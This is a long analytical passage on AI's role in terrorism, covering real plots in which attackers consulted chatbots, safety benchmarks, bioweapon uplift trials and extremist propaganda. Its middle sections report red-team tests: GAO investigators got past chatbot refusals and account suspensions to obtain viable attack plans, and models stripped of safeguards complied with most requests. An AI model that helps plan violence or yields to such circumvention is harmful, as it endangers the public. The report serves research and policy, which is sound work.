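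Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, argues that counting only launched attacks gives a misleading picture of what terrorists are trying to do. The dataset, which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built over nearly two decades, includes foiled plots as well as launched attacks. The University of Oslo's essay *Foiled plots* describes a master's thesis about terrorism in Europe that did not cover a single attack and was submitted in the month when jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. The plots that the police had been stopping were a better guide to what was coming than the lack of attacks. Foiled plots also tend to be more complicated. In START's data, bombings were more common among foiled plots than among launched attacks, so a list of launched attacks makes knives and vehicles look more popular with plotters than they are.

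### Why simple methods took over

Even so, attackers in the West moved towards simple weapons. Bombs had proved unreliable even for people with some training. Four men killed 52 people with bombs in London on 7 July 2005, but when another four tried something similar two weeks later, none of their bombs exploded properly. In 2010, a man who had spent a few days learning about explosives with the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square, but it did not go off.

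Training was one reason for the change. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan camps at the end of 2001, and recruits who still got abroad had less time with instructors than earlier recruits. They could not practise at home without alarming neighbours. Unlike guerrillas, who can soon try again after a mistake, plotters in Western cities usually get one attempt, often months after their last lesson.

Complex attacks also need more people and more time, and both raise the risk of discovery. An attacker who tells nobody and uses something already in the house avoids most of that risk.

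The kind of recruit changed as well. By the mid-2010s, the Islamic State had many sympathizers in Europe and North America whom it had never met and could not train. It told those who couldn't travel to Syria to attack at home with whatever they had. These attacks required little money or supervision from the group's leaders, but the leaders gave up control over the target and timing. Most of the attacks killed few people, though in Nice in 2016 a man driving a lorry killed 86.

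An attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 combined simple and complex methods. The attacker killed 14 people with a pickup truck, but two bombs he had left nearby did not explode. Police shot him within minutes, so he may not have had time to set them off. Broekaert and Clarke mention that he had used smart glasses, an ordinary consumer product, while preparing. They think this fits Cronin's criteria, under which even attackers who adopt new gadgets prefer simple ones.

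The move to simple methods limits how much AI can help. A person with a knife or a car needs little technical advice, so even excellent advice would not improve the odds by much. Bombs and other complex weapons fail more often and depend more on knowledge, so advice could make a larger difference there. The clearest sign that AI was relieving the shortage of skill would be lone actors and small cells starting to succeed with methods they used to get wrong.

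### AI in real plots

Three research groups have collected cases of plotters using AI. ICCT identified at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026, and its study analyses twelve. The study concentrates on the use of AI to prepare violence and leaves out the much larger number of extremists who use AI for propaganda.

Hadley's organization, Tech Against Terrorism, keeps a broader incident tracker. According to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by July the tracker contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so not all cases involve an ideology.

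In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, an analysis for the website Militant Wire, Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own database of plots and attacks from that year. They found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation with it. Extremists already did most of this with forums and messaging apps. The pictures are harder to explain as a search for information, and may have strengthened the plotters' resolve more than they improved their skill.

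The published totals for the tracker do not separate attacks that went ahead from plots that the police stopped, so they give no success rate. The cases that have attracted most attention had these outcomes:

| Case | What AI was reportedly used for | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and tactics | Explosion; only the attacker died |
| Florida, 2025 | Planning a shooting | Shooting carried out |
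| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Manifesto and plan | Three girls stabbed |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Learning about explosives | Deadly bombing |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Guidance, according to a lawsuit | Eight people killed |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible planning, according to police | Arrest before any attack |

Attackers carried out five of the six, a far higher share than the fifth or so of plots that had any success in START's data. The difference is very weak evidence about AI's effect, because journalists and researchers look most closely at attacks that were carried out. After a shooting, investigators search the attacker's devices, and what they find becomes public in court or in the press. Plotters who consulted a chatbot and then gave up are missing from these cases, just as plotters who gave up are missing from the older datasets.

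The six cases also show little return to complex methods. Three of the attackers used guns or a knife, and only the attacks in Las Vegas and Delhi involved explosives. The Las Vegas attacker was a serving special forces soldier with far more training than most people who might ask a chatbot the same questions. The Delhi case is the most worrying of the six because people died and because knowledge matters when working with explosives. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism connects that attack with research that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda did on ChatGPT. But the principal accused reportedly learned from YouTube too, and the accounts do not establish which source supplied anything he needed.

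### What a count of cases can show

Ordinary chatbot use could by itself account for a count of thirty public AI-assisted cases. If half of all plotters asked a chatbot about something connected with their plans, more than twenty of the 45 attacks recorded in the EU in 2025 would count as AI-assisted, even if AI changed the outcome of none of them. The one-half share is an assumption, but any similar share would lead to a comparable count.

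The death toll has a similar weakness. More than 70 deaths in more than 30 cases is a little over two per case, and a few deadly attacks could account for most of the total. The toll includes every death in these cases, whether the attacker had asked a chatbot one question or relied on it for months.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare plots that used it with similar plots that did not. They have far too few cases to do this. Suppose that 20 percent of plots succeed without AI and 30 percent succeed with it, a large improvement. Researchers would need around 290 plots of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In a sample of twelve, AI would raise the expected number of successes from 2.4 to 3.6, which researchers could not distinguish from chance.

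According to Europol, jihadists completed six of 24 attacks in the EU in 2024 and nine of 24 in 2025. The increase coincided with the spread of AI-assisted plots, but a change this small could easily be due to chance.

Case studies might be better evidence than counts. The most convincing case would be a plotter who tried something and failed, asked a chatbot what was wrong, and then succeeded. Some of the former Boko Haram members described episodes of roughly this kind. Failed attempts to get help are just as informative, but they rarely become public. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports one, in which users in Yemen tried to build missiles with the help of an Anthropic model and did not succeed.

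The counts probably also understate how often plotters use AI. In his article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions that mention AI a lagging indicator, because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and only cover cases that reached a charge. He expects the current total to look "quaint" before long. He is probably right, but even a much larger count would not show how many of the attacks AI had made possible or more deadly.

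### Three tests of chatbots

Real cases provide so little evidence of what AI contributed that several organizations have tested chatbots directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran its tests with CNN. Tech Against Terrorism built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (CT-AI) and published it in July 2026. The US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests for Senator Maggie Hassan.

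| | CCDH and CNN | CT-AI benchmark | GAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of tests | November–December 2025 | Published July 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Systems | 10 popular chatbots | 27 models, 23 of them open-weight | The 4 most used chatbots |
| What the testers assessed | 720 responses across 18 scenarios | Nearly 2,500 responses to single questions | One attempt per chatbot to obtain an attack plan |
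| Main result | Help in about three-quarters of responses | Usable help in about a third of responses | Plans that GAO judged viable from all 4 |

In the CCDH test, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The number of responses Cueto gives in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* works out to four per chatbot in each scenario. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers included clues to the user's intentions in the conversations, such as racist remarks, to see whether the chatbots would notice.

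Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 percent of its responses, compared with 12 percent across all ten chatbots.

The companies disputed some of this. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes OpenAI as calling the methods "flawed and misleading". OpenAI also said it had since updated its model. Google said the test had used an older model that no longer ran Gemini. Meta said it had fixed the problem the researchers identified, and that it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks.

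Some of the help chatbots gave in the CCDH test, such as maps, is information anyone can look up. The test is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots missed obvious danger signs than that they gave users a new ability. Missing those signs is still a serious failing when the user appears to be 13, because an adult who heard the same remarks would be expected to stop and ask questions.

The CT-AI benchmark comes closer to measuring uplift, because it compares a model's answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar length of time. Of all responses, 57 percent were refusals, and another 15 percent began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave help beyond the web search. Since refusals could not have done so, roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses did.

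Refusals varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some simpler weapons. They complied with around two-thirds of requests about operational security and the planning of tasks by AI agents. Hadley thinks developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Those priorities may be reasonable for limiting uplift, because novices most need technical help with explosives, while an attacker with a simple weapon gains little from a model's answer. The weaker protection on operational security is more troubling, because small cells and lone actors depend heavily on going unnoticed.

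Compliance also varied with the user's stated purpose, from 17 to 42 percent for the same technical content. A safeguard that relies on what users say about themselves will stop honest and careless users more reliably than deceptive ones.

Hadley describes every figure from the pilot as a lower bound. The testers covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, and they asked each question once, in English, without arguing or following up, so a persistent user might well get more help. But some features of the test push the figures up. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the share of refusals from 57 to about 61 percent. The average also counts a little-used open-weight model as much as a chatbot with hundreds of millions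 of users.

A third of the responses in the benchmark were helpful, although ICCT summarizes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers. The models differed widely in safety. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so open weights alone did not make a model with its safeguards intact more likely to help.

GAO's test was much smaller but more detailed. Its staff chose two scenarios, one aimed at mass casualties and the other at economic harm, and randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to each. All four chatbots at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards in every case. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.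 It published the report on 18 November 2026 without revealing which company's chatbot had produced which plan.

By "viable", GAO meant that it judged the information sufficient for planning and carrying out an attack. Nobody carried out the plans, and GAO worked with experts to decide which parts it could safely check. The investigators ran the experiment once with each chatbot, according to ABC News. All four attempts succeeded, so the safeguards could fail on every product tested. A single run on each is not enough to estimate how often they would fail, or to tell whether an ordinary user would have done as well as the investigators.

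Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, acknowledged these efforts but still concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. The companies have since released newer models, and GAO's results do not show how those would perform.

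### The October results

Tech Against Terrorism repeated its exercise on a larger scale in the autumn. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on 9 October 2026 that three in five of the more than 130 models tested had failed. Some prompts began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm.

The October result looks much worse than the July result, but they are not directly comparable because the July figure is a share of responses and the October figure is a share of models. The October standard was also strict, since a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. If a test had 300 such questions, a model that fully answered only three in every thousand would have about a 59 percent chance of failing. The October result is therefore compatible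 with many models refusing nearly always.

There is a good argument for being that strict, since a plotter may need only one answer. But such a pass rate is a poor measure of how hard that answer would be to get, and it doesn't improve when a developer reduces slips from thirty to one.

The new results also confirmed that models' safety depends heavily on their safeguards staying in place. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that one of Meta's small open-weight models scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. Every version with its safeguards removed failed. Yet the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The danger from modified models is therefore still mostly potential, whereas the known plots involved ordinary commercial products.

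Tech Against Terrorism proposed independent benchmarks, stronger protection against the removal of safeguards, and limits on distributing modified models. Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, said that it moderates content that breaks its rules but that some of the report's recommendations could harm open research.

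### From an answer to an attack

All of these tests measure whether a model will help and how good its information is, so they cover only the knowing side of the earlier distinction between knowing and doing. A person with an accurate plan must still obtain what it requires, do unfamiliar work without a teacher, avoid arrest while preparing, and then go through with it, which many people who talk about violence never do.

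Testers also have advantages that a plotter lacks. GAO's investigators were professionals who could ask experts whether an answer was sound, and they did not have to fear that a suspended account would lead the police to them. A frightened 17-year-old might give up at the first refusal, or believe a wrong answer and waste weeks on it.

Researchers could not safely or ethically fill this gap by giving some novices a chatbot and others only a search engine, then comparing what they managed to do with real weapons in real attacks. They could compare the two groups on harmless tasks that require similar skills, but those tasks would not test nerve or involve the fear of arrest.

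In his article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Hadley argues that a chatbot's small contributions add up over a long exchange with someone who is radicalizing alone, even if it withholds technical instructions. He says sceptics imagine instead a single decisive paragraph that enables someone to build a device they otherwise couldn't.

If this is right, the single-question tests miss part of the danger, including that a sympathetic chatbot could strengthen an attacker's nerve. The Pirkkala attacker reportedly spent months using a chatbot to work on his manifesto and plan, which resembles the relationship Hadley describes much more than a list of questions does. The virtual planners Dass describes also worked on people's motivation.

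The reply is weaker where the obstacle is practice or materials, because even a hundred small improvements to a plan supply neither. Each further week of conversation also gives a relative or the provider more time to notice. Hadley's argument also assumes that the added effects all push towards violence, and they may not. Claude tried to dissuade the supposed 13-year-olds in about three-quarters of its responses and often suggested a crisis line. Months of that might weaken someone's resolve, or it might send them to a more agreeable chatbot. No study has followed real users for long enough to find out which is more common.

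## Chemical and biological weapons

Many plotters fail with ordinary bombs, and chemical and biological weapons are harder to make and use. Few groups have tried, partly because guns and explosives suit most militants well enough, scientists seldom volunteer to help, and a weapon that spreads out of control could kill a group's own sympathizers. After the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) found that, about 25 years after Aum was active, those predictions had not come true.

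Most of the attacks that hurt people came from attackers with unusual advantages. The Islamic State made crude chemical weapons while it governed territory in Iraq and Syria. A religious commune in Oregon with its own medical laboratory made 751 people ill in 1984, though nobody died. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from an army laboratory scientist who had worked on the disease for years. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this.

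### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the best-studied case because a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. The think tank CNAS published the results as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, second edition, 2012). Philipp Bleek draws out the lessons for other groups in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum Shinrikyo had members, money and scientific training that most groups lack. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and about two dozen properties, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the sect repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, it did not harm anyone with them.

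Secrecy hampered the sect's weapons work. The leaders avoided legitimate suppliers because an order might be traced, and relied instead on worse sources and personal contacts. In 1990 police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992, about two years later.

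Haste hindered the program just as much. Members produced enormous quantities of material without evidence that it was dangerous, and released it even after a test on animals showed no effect. The leader, Shoko Asahara, changed direction on a whim, and the sect was distracted by earthquake machines, uranium prospecting and a surplus military helicopter. About a dozen people in his inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, while ordinary members often worked in the production facilities without knowing what they were for, so few people could notice a mistake. Anyone who did had reason to keep quiet, because in 1989 the sect had killed a member who tried to leave.

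Bleek thinks that if Aum had solved any one of its technical problems, several others would still have stopped it. In the chain model, improving one stage helps little when several others are close to zero. But he also thinks bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. Better advice would have helped Aum only if its leaders had listened, and they had already ignored their own test.

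The sect had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect still needed trained chemists and its own production facilities. Despite its spending, the subway attack killed one person fewer than the 2025 New Orleans truck attack.

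Al-Qaeda had less money and time for this work. In 2001 a Malaysian member with a biology degree from California spent several months trying to set up a laboratory near Kandahar, until the American invasion ended the project. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's second most senior figure, had written in 1999 that al-Qaeda became interested in such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. By contrast, Asahara decided after his failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts.

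### Tacit knowledge and teamwork

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines past state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and finds that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success. The experts also had to work together and learn from one another over a long period, which depended on how managers ran the programme. A secret group would find this difficult because it divides up the work to protect itself and cannot ask outsiders for help.

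She has extended the argument to AI. According to a summary from George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she believes new tools bring their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity research group SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, manual skill, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which thousands of students acquire every year.

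Those students have teachers, working laboratories and no need to hide, so their success is weak evidence of what a clandestine cell could do. Still, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is strongest for long projects that require judgement and teamwork, and it doesn't establish that every laboratory skill is beyond a novice. A large experiment has directly tested some of the easier skills.

### A laboratory trial with novices

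Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI.

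Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
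| Same task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The gap in the cell-growing task was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among those who attended regularly. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, they estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

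The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand technique. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and AI users came to think it less useful over the weeks.

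However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on mentoring. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Very few participants completed all three central tasks, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that a whole project is much harder than its parts. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts, since participants did not have to find materials, build a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or keep any of it secret.

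### What newer models change

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that some of the novices' failures in the trial came from using the wrong components or method. The obvious explanation had been that they knew what to do but lacked the practical skill. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for one task as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several options, of which only some were right. In their last attempts, 27 used the wrong components and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

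So the chance of carrying out the work, given the right plan, may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 20 percent implied by the raw count of 12 in 60. In the earlier model, that puts the probability of knowing what to do at about 0.48 and of doing it at 0.41. If better advice raised the first to 0.95 and everyone managed the hands-on part equally well, success would roughly double, to 39 percent. The second condition is doubtful because people who could not spot a wrong answer may also be less skilled at lab work.

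Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to show more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed internet-only novices on computer-based tasks, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as the internet-only novices, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, report that many tasks in standard tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks.

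These results are now a better guide than the 2025 trial to the quality of models' advice. They don't replace the trial's findings about novices' practical laboratory work, because nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. One reason is that such trials are expensive and slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. At that pace, the models tested will usually be outdated by the time the results are published.

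### Where developers place their models

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before such a trial could finish. Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons.

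Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and even its small Haiku 5.5 model as having reached the lower threshold, and uses automated filters to block dangerous requests. This classification is mainly a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the lower threshold, and that it has been "conservatively" assuming so. OpenAI similarly added biology safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

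Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic therefore placed it below the higher threshold. In November the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and lets biomedical research organizations apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

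A model below the higher threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, published in June, placed that model below the threshold too. But the company called the judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. These judgements also depend heavily on experts' opinions. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how much Anthropic relies on tests that need many hours of human work.

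### Small probabilities and vast harm

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think that advice is the wrong concern. An attacker must want to cause a catastrophe, obtain materials that governments and suppliers try to control, and practise without getting caught or poisoned. If almost nobody meets all those conditions, better advice would help almost nobody. Analysts have also expected each new biological technology since the 1980s to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs, and so far none has.

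A small rise in a tiny probability can still matter when the harm is vast. Suppose that conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI makes it 10 percent deadlier, adding 500 deaths a year. Suppose, for comparison, that a successful biological attack would kill ten million people and that AI doubles the chance of one.

| Yearly chance of the attack without AI | With AI | Extra expected deaths a year |
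| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 10,000 |

The catastrophic risk outweighs the conventional one if the original chance is above 1 in 20,000 a year. We can't tell from history whether it is. Even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 95 percent probability of no attack in fifty years, so the lack of attacks so far is compatible with every row. This uncertainty is both a strength and a weakness of the expected-harm argument. Someone who picks the bottom row can justify almost any precaution, someone who picks the top row can justify very few, and neither can prove the other wrong.

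The assumed doubling is also open to dispute, because better laboratory work does not translate directly into more attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 2025 trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgement, and it covers more than terrorism. The forecasters evidently thought that much of the laboratory gain would not lead to more outbreaks. A fivefold effect is also nearly twice the upper end of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for mid-2025 models.

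On balance, the sceptics are right that the evidence shows no militant group close to such a weapon. But they are confident partly because novices have tended to get bad advice, and that reason has weakened within a year. Guarding against a catastrophe can be justified even if it is unlikely, but those who argue for it should admit how little anyone knows about how likely it was to begin with.

### Actors without restraint

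Dependence on supporters discourages many groups from indiscriminate killing, but only if those supporters would object. It did not restrain Aum, which had thousands of followers. The group came to believe that only its followers would survive the apocalypse, so killing outsiders did not lower its standing with them.

Nihilistic violent extremists, the FBI's term for people who hate society and want to bring it down through indiscriminate chaos, have even less to hold them back. They have no supporters to lose and no political demand that mass death would discredit. Many are teenagers who know each other only online, so they have no money, laboratory or colleagues. Until now, the people most willing to kill without limit have usually had little ability to do it.

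AI could narrow that gap from either end. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that weak actors become the more likely perpetrators as the number of difficult steps falls. Even if that number fell sharply, an isolated teenager would still face most of the obstacles that participants in the 2025 trial did not have to face.

A trained scientist with a grievance would face fewer of these bottlenecks, as the FBI's account of the anthrax letters suggests, and would be better at noticing when a model was wrong. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, where scientists used Claude for research that worried the company. These cases do not by themselves show that anyone intended harm, because research that could contribute to a weapon often has a legitimate purpose too. But the scientists already had the practical skill that most of the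 trial's novices lacked.

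## Propaganda and recruitment

Propaganda takes far less skill to make than a weapon, and extremists have been making it with generative AI since at least 2023. To benefit from it, a group has to get it past social media moderators, catch people's attention, change their minds, and turn some of the sympathisers into members or attackers. AI has clearly made production easier, but how much it has changed the later stages is disputed.

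### Production and translation

Extremist groups used to be short of people who could do media work. The terrorism researcher Miron Lakomy, cited in Baele and Brace's *AI Extremism* (2024), called this shortage one of the most important bottlenecks in terrorist communication online. It mattered less to the Islamic State, which had a professional media operation at its height. More than 107 unofficial outlets have also supported the group, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's investigation *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026). Baele and Brace think one person with AI can now put together a whole illustrated magazine in a day.

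The clearest measurement of this gain comes from a Russian-backed propaganda site. The site published significantly more after it adopted AI, and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to a study described by Dolan (2025) in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. *Beyond speculation* (2025) documents a growing amount of machine-written text in collections of real disinformation. Neither study is about violent groups, but a group with few staff should save at least as large a share of its labour.

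Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor the Islamic State's online networks, first saw supporters use AI-generated images in 2023. After gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video news bulletin about the attack, read by an AI-generated presenter. An expert quoted by the news site Context called the propaganda "average" but thought the video showed how supporters could increase production. Supporters have since used AI for chants, speech and translation, and the group's official outlets also appear to have used it for images and translation.

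Al-Qaeda's networks use AI in similar ways. Harmouch (2026) reports in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* that by 2023 al-Qaeda supporters were sharing images that were probably AI-generated, and that an al-Qaeda-linked outlet published a guide to chatbots in 2024. In July 2025 the United Nations reported that al-Shabaab was using AI to translate its messages.

On the far right, users of the message board 4chan have shared AI-made racist images and adapted an open-weight language model to write antisemitic text. During and after the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts posted AI pictures of muscular Irishmen among Irish flags. The pictures were meant to glamorize the rioters, and Baele and Brace point out that the images were obviously fake and not meant to pass as photographs.

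Baele's 2026 handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes extremists' use of the technology as still "sporadic and disjointed", without a coherent strategy.

### Attitudes to the technology

Jihadists have little ideological difficulty using tools made by their enemies. Broekaert and Clarke cite research finding that jihadists generally treat technology as morally neutral, while racially and ethnically motivated extremists distrust technology companies and prefer to develop their own tools. The far-right social network Gab, for instance, has built its own chatbots. This distrust has limits, since far-right users still rely heavily on commercial image generators.

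In June 2025, the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch called learning about AI an individual religious duty for every Muslim. It soon withdrew that label, reportedly because other jihadists had ridiculed it, but kept the practical advice. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for modest-fashion business ideas.

Harmouch sees this as typical of a movement that acts quickly and corrects its doctrine afterwards. Al-Qaeda has traditionally been more patient, because it expects to outlast enemies that have better technology. In 2025 a pro-al-Qaeda outlet, the Anaziat Foundation, published six instalments of a series of Western strategic writing translated into Arabic, including texts on whether AI changes the nature of war. The series repeatedly emphasized the importance of will and endurance, but did not reject AI.

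This contrast should be treated with some caution because it fits what scholars already knew about the two movements. The evidence for al-Qaeda's view comes largely from one supporters' outlet and the articles by other people that it selected. Harmouch acknowledges that in practice both movements use AI for many of the same things.

### Whether experts can spot machine-made text

Extremist communities have their own jargon, and a clumsy imitation is easy to spot. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to write like members of these communities. They trained a version of GPT-3, released in 2020, on paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and posts from forums of incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They then showed real and generated samples to academics who had published research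 on the language of these groups.

In the first task, the academics had to say which texts came from the group in question, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. According to CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, an earlier guide to the research, they attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87 percent of their judgements, about one percentage point more often than the genuine ones. In the second task, they knew that a machine had written some of the texts, and they did only slightly better than chance.

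The second result is better evidence on detection, because nobody in the first task was trying to spot machine-written text. Both tasks also somewhat overstate the model's ability. It produced a lot of obviously unusable text, and most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon corrected small mistakes. Longer texts needed more correction. Newer models write far better than GPT-3, so this editing probably takes less work now.

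AI also seems able to imitate particular people. In a 2026 experiment by Herbold and colleagues, reported by 404 Media, participants compared real people's answers to questions with a chatbot's impersonations of those people. More than half rated the chatbot as more authentic than the person.

These experiments show that readers accept the text as genuine, but not that it persuades anyone. Even genuine Islamic State magazines persuade almost nobody who sees them.

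### Lost legitimacy and lost authenticity

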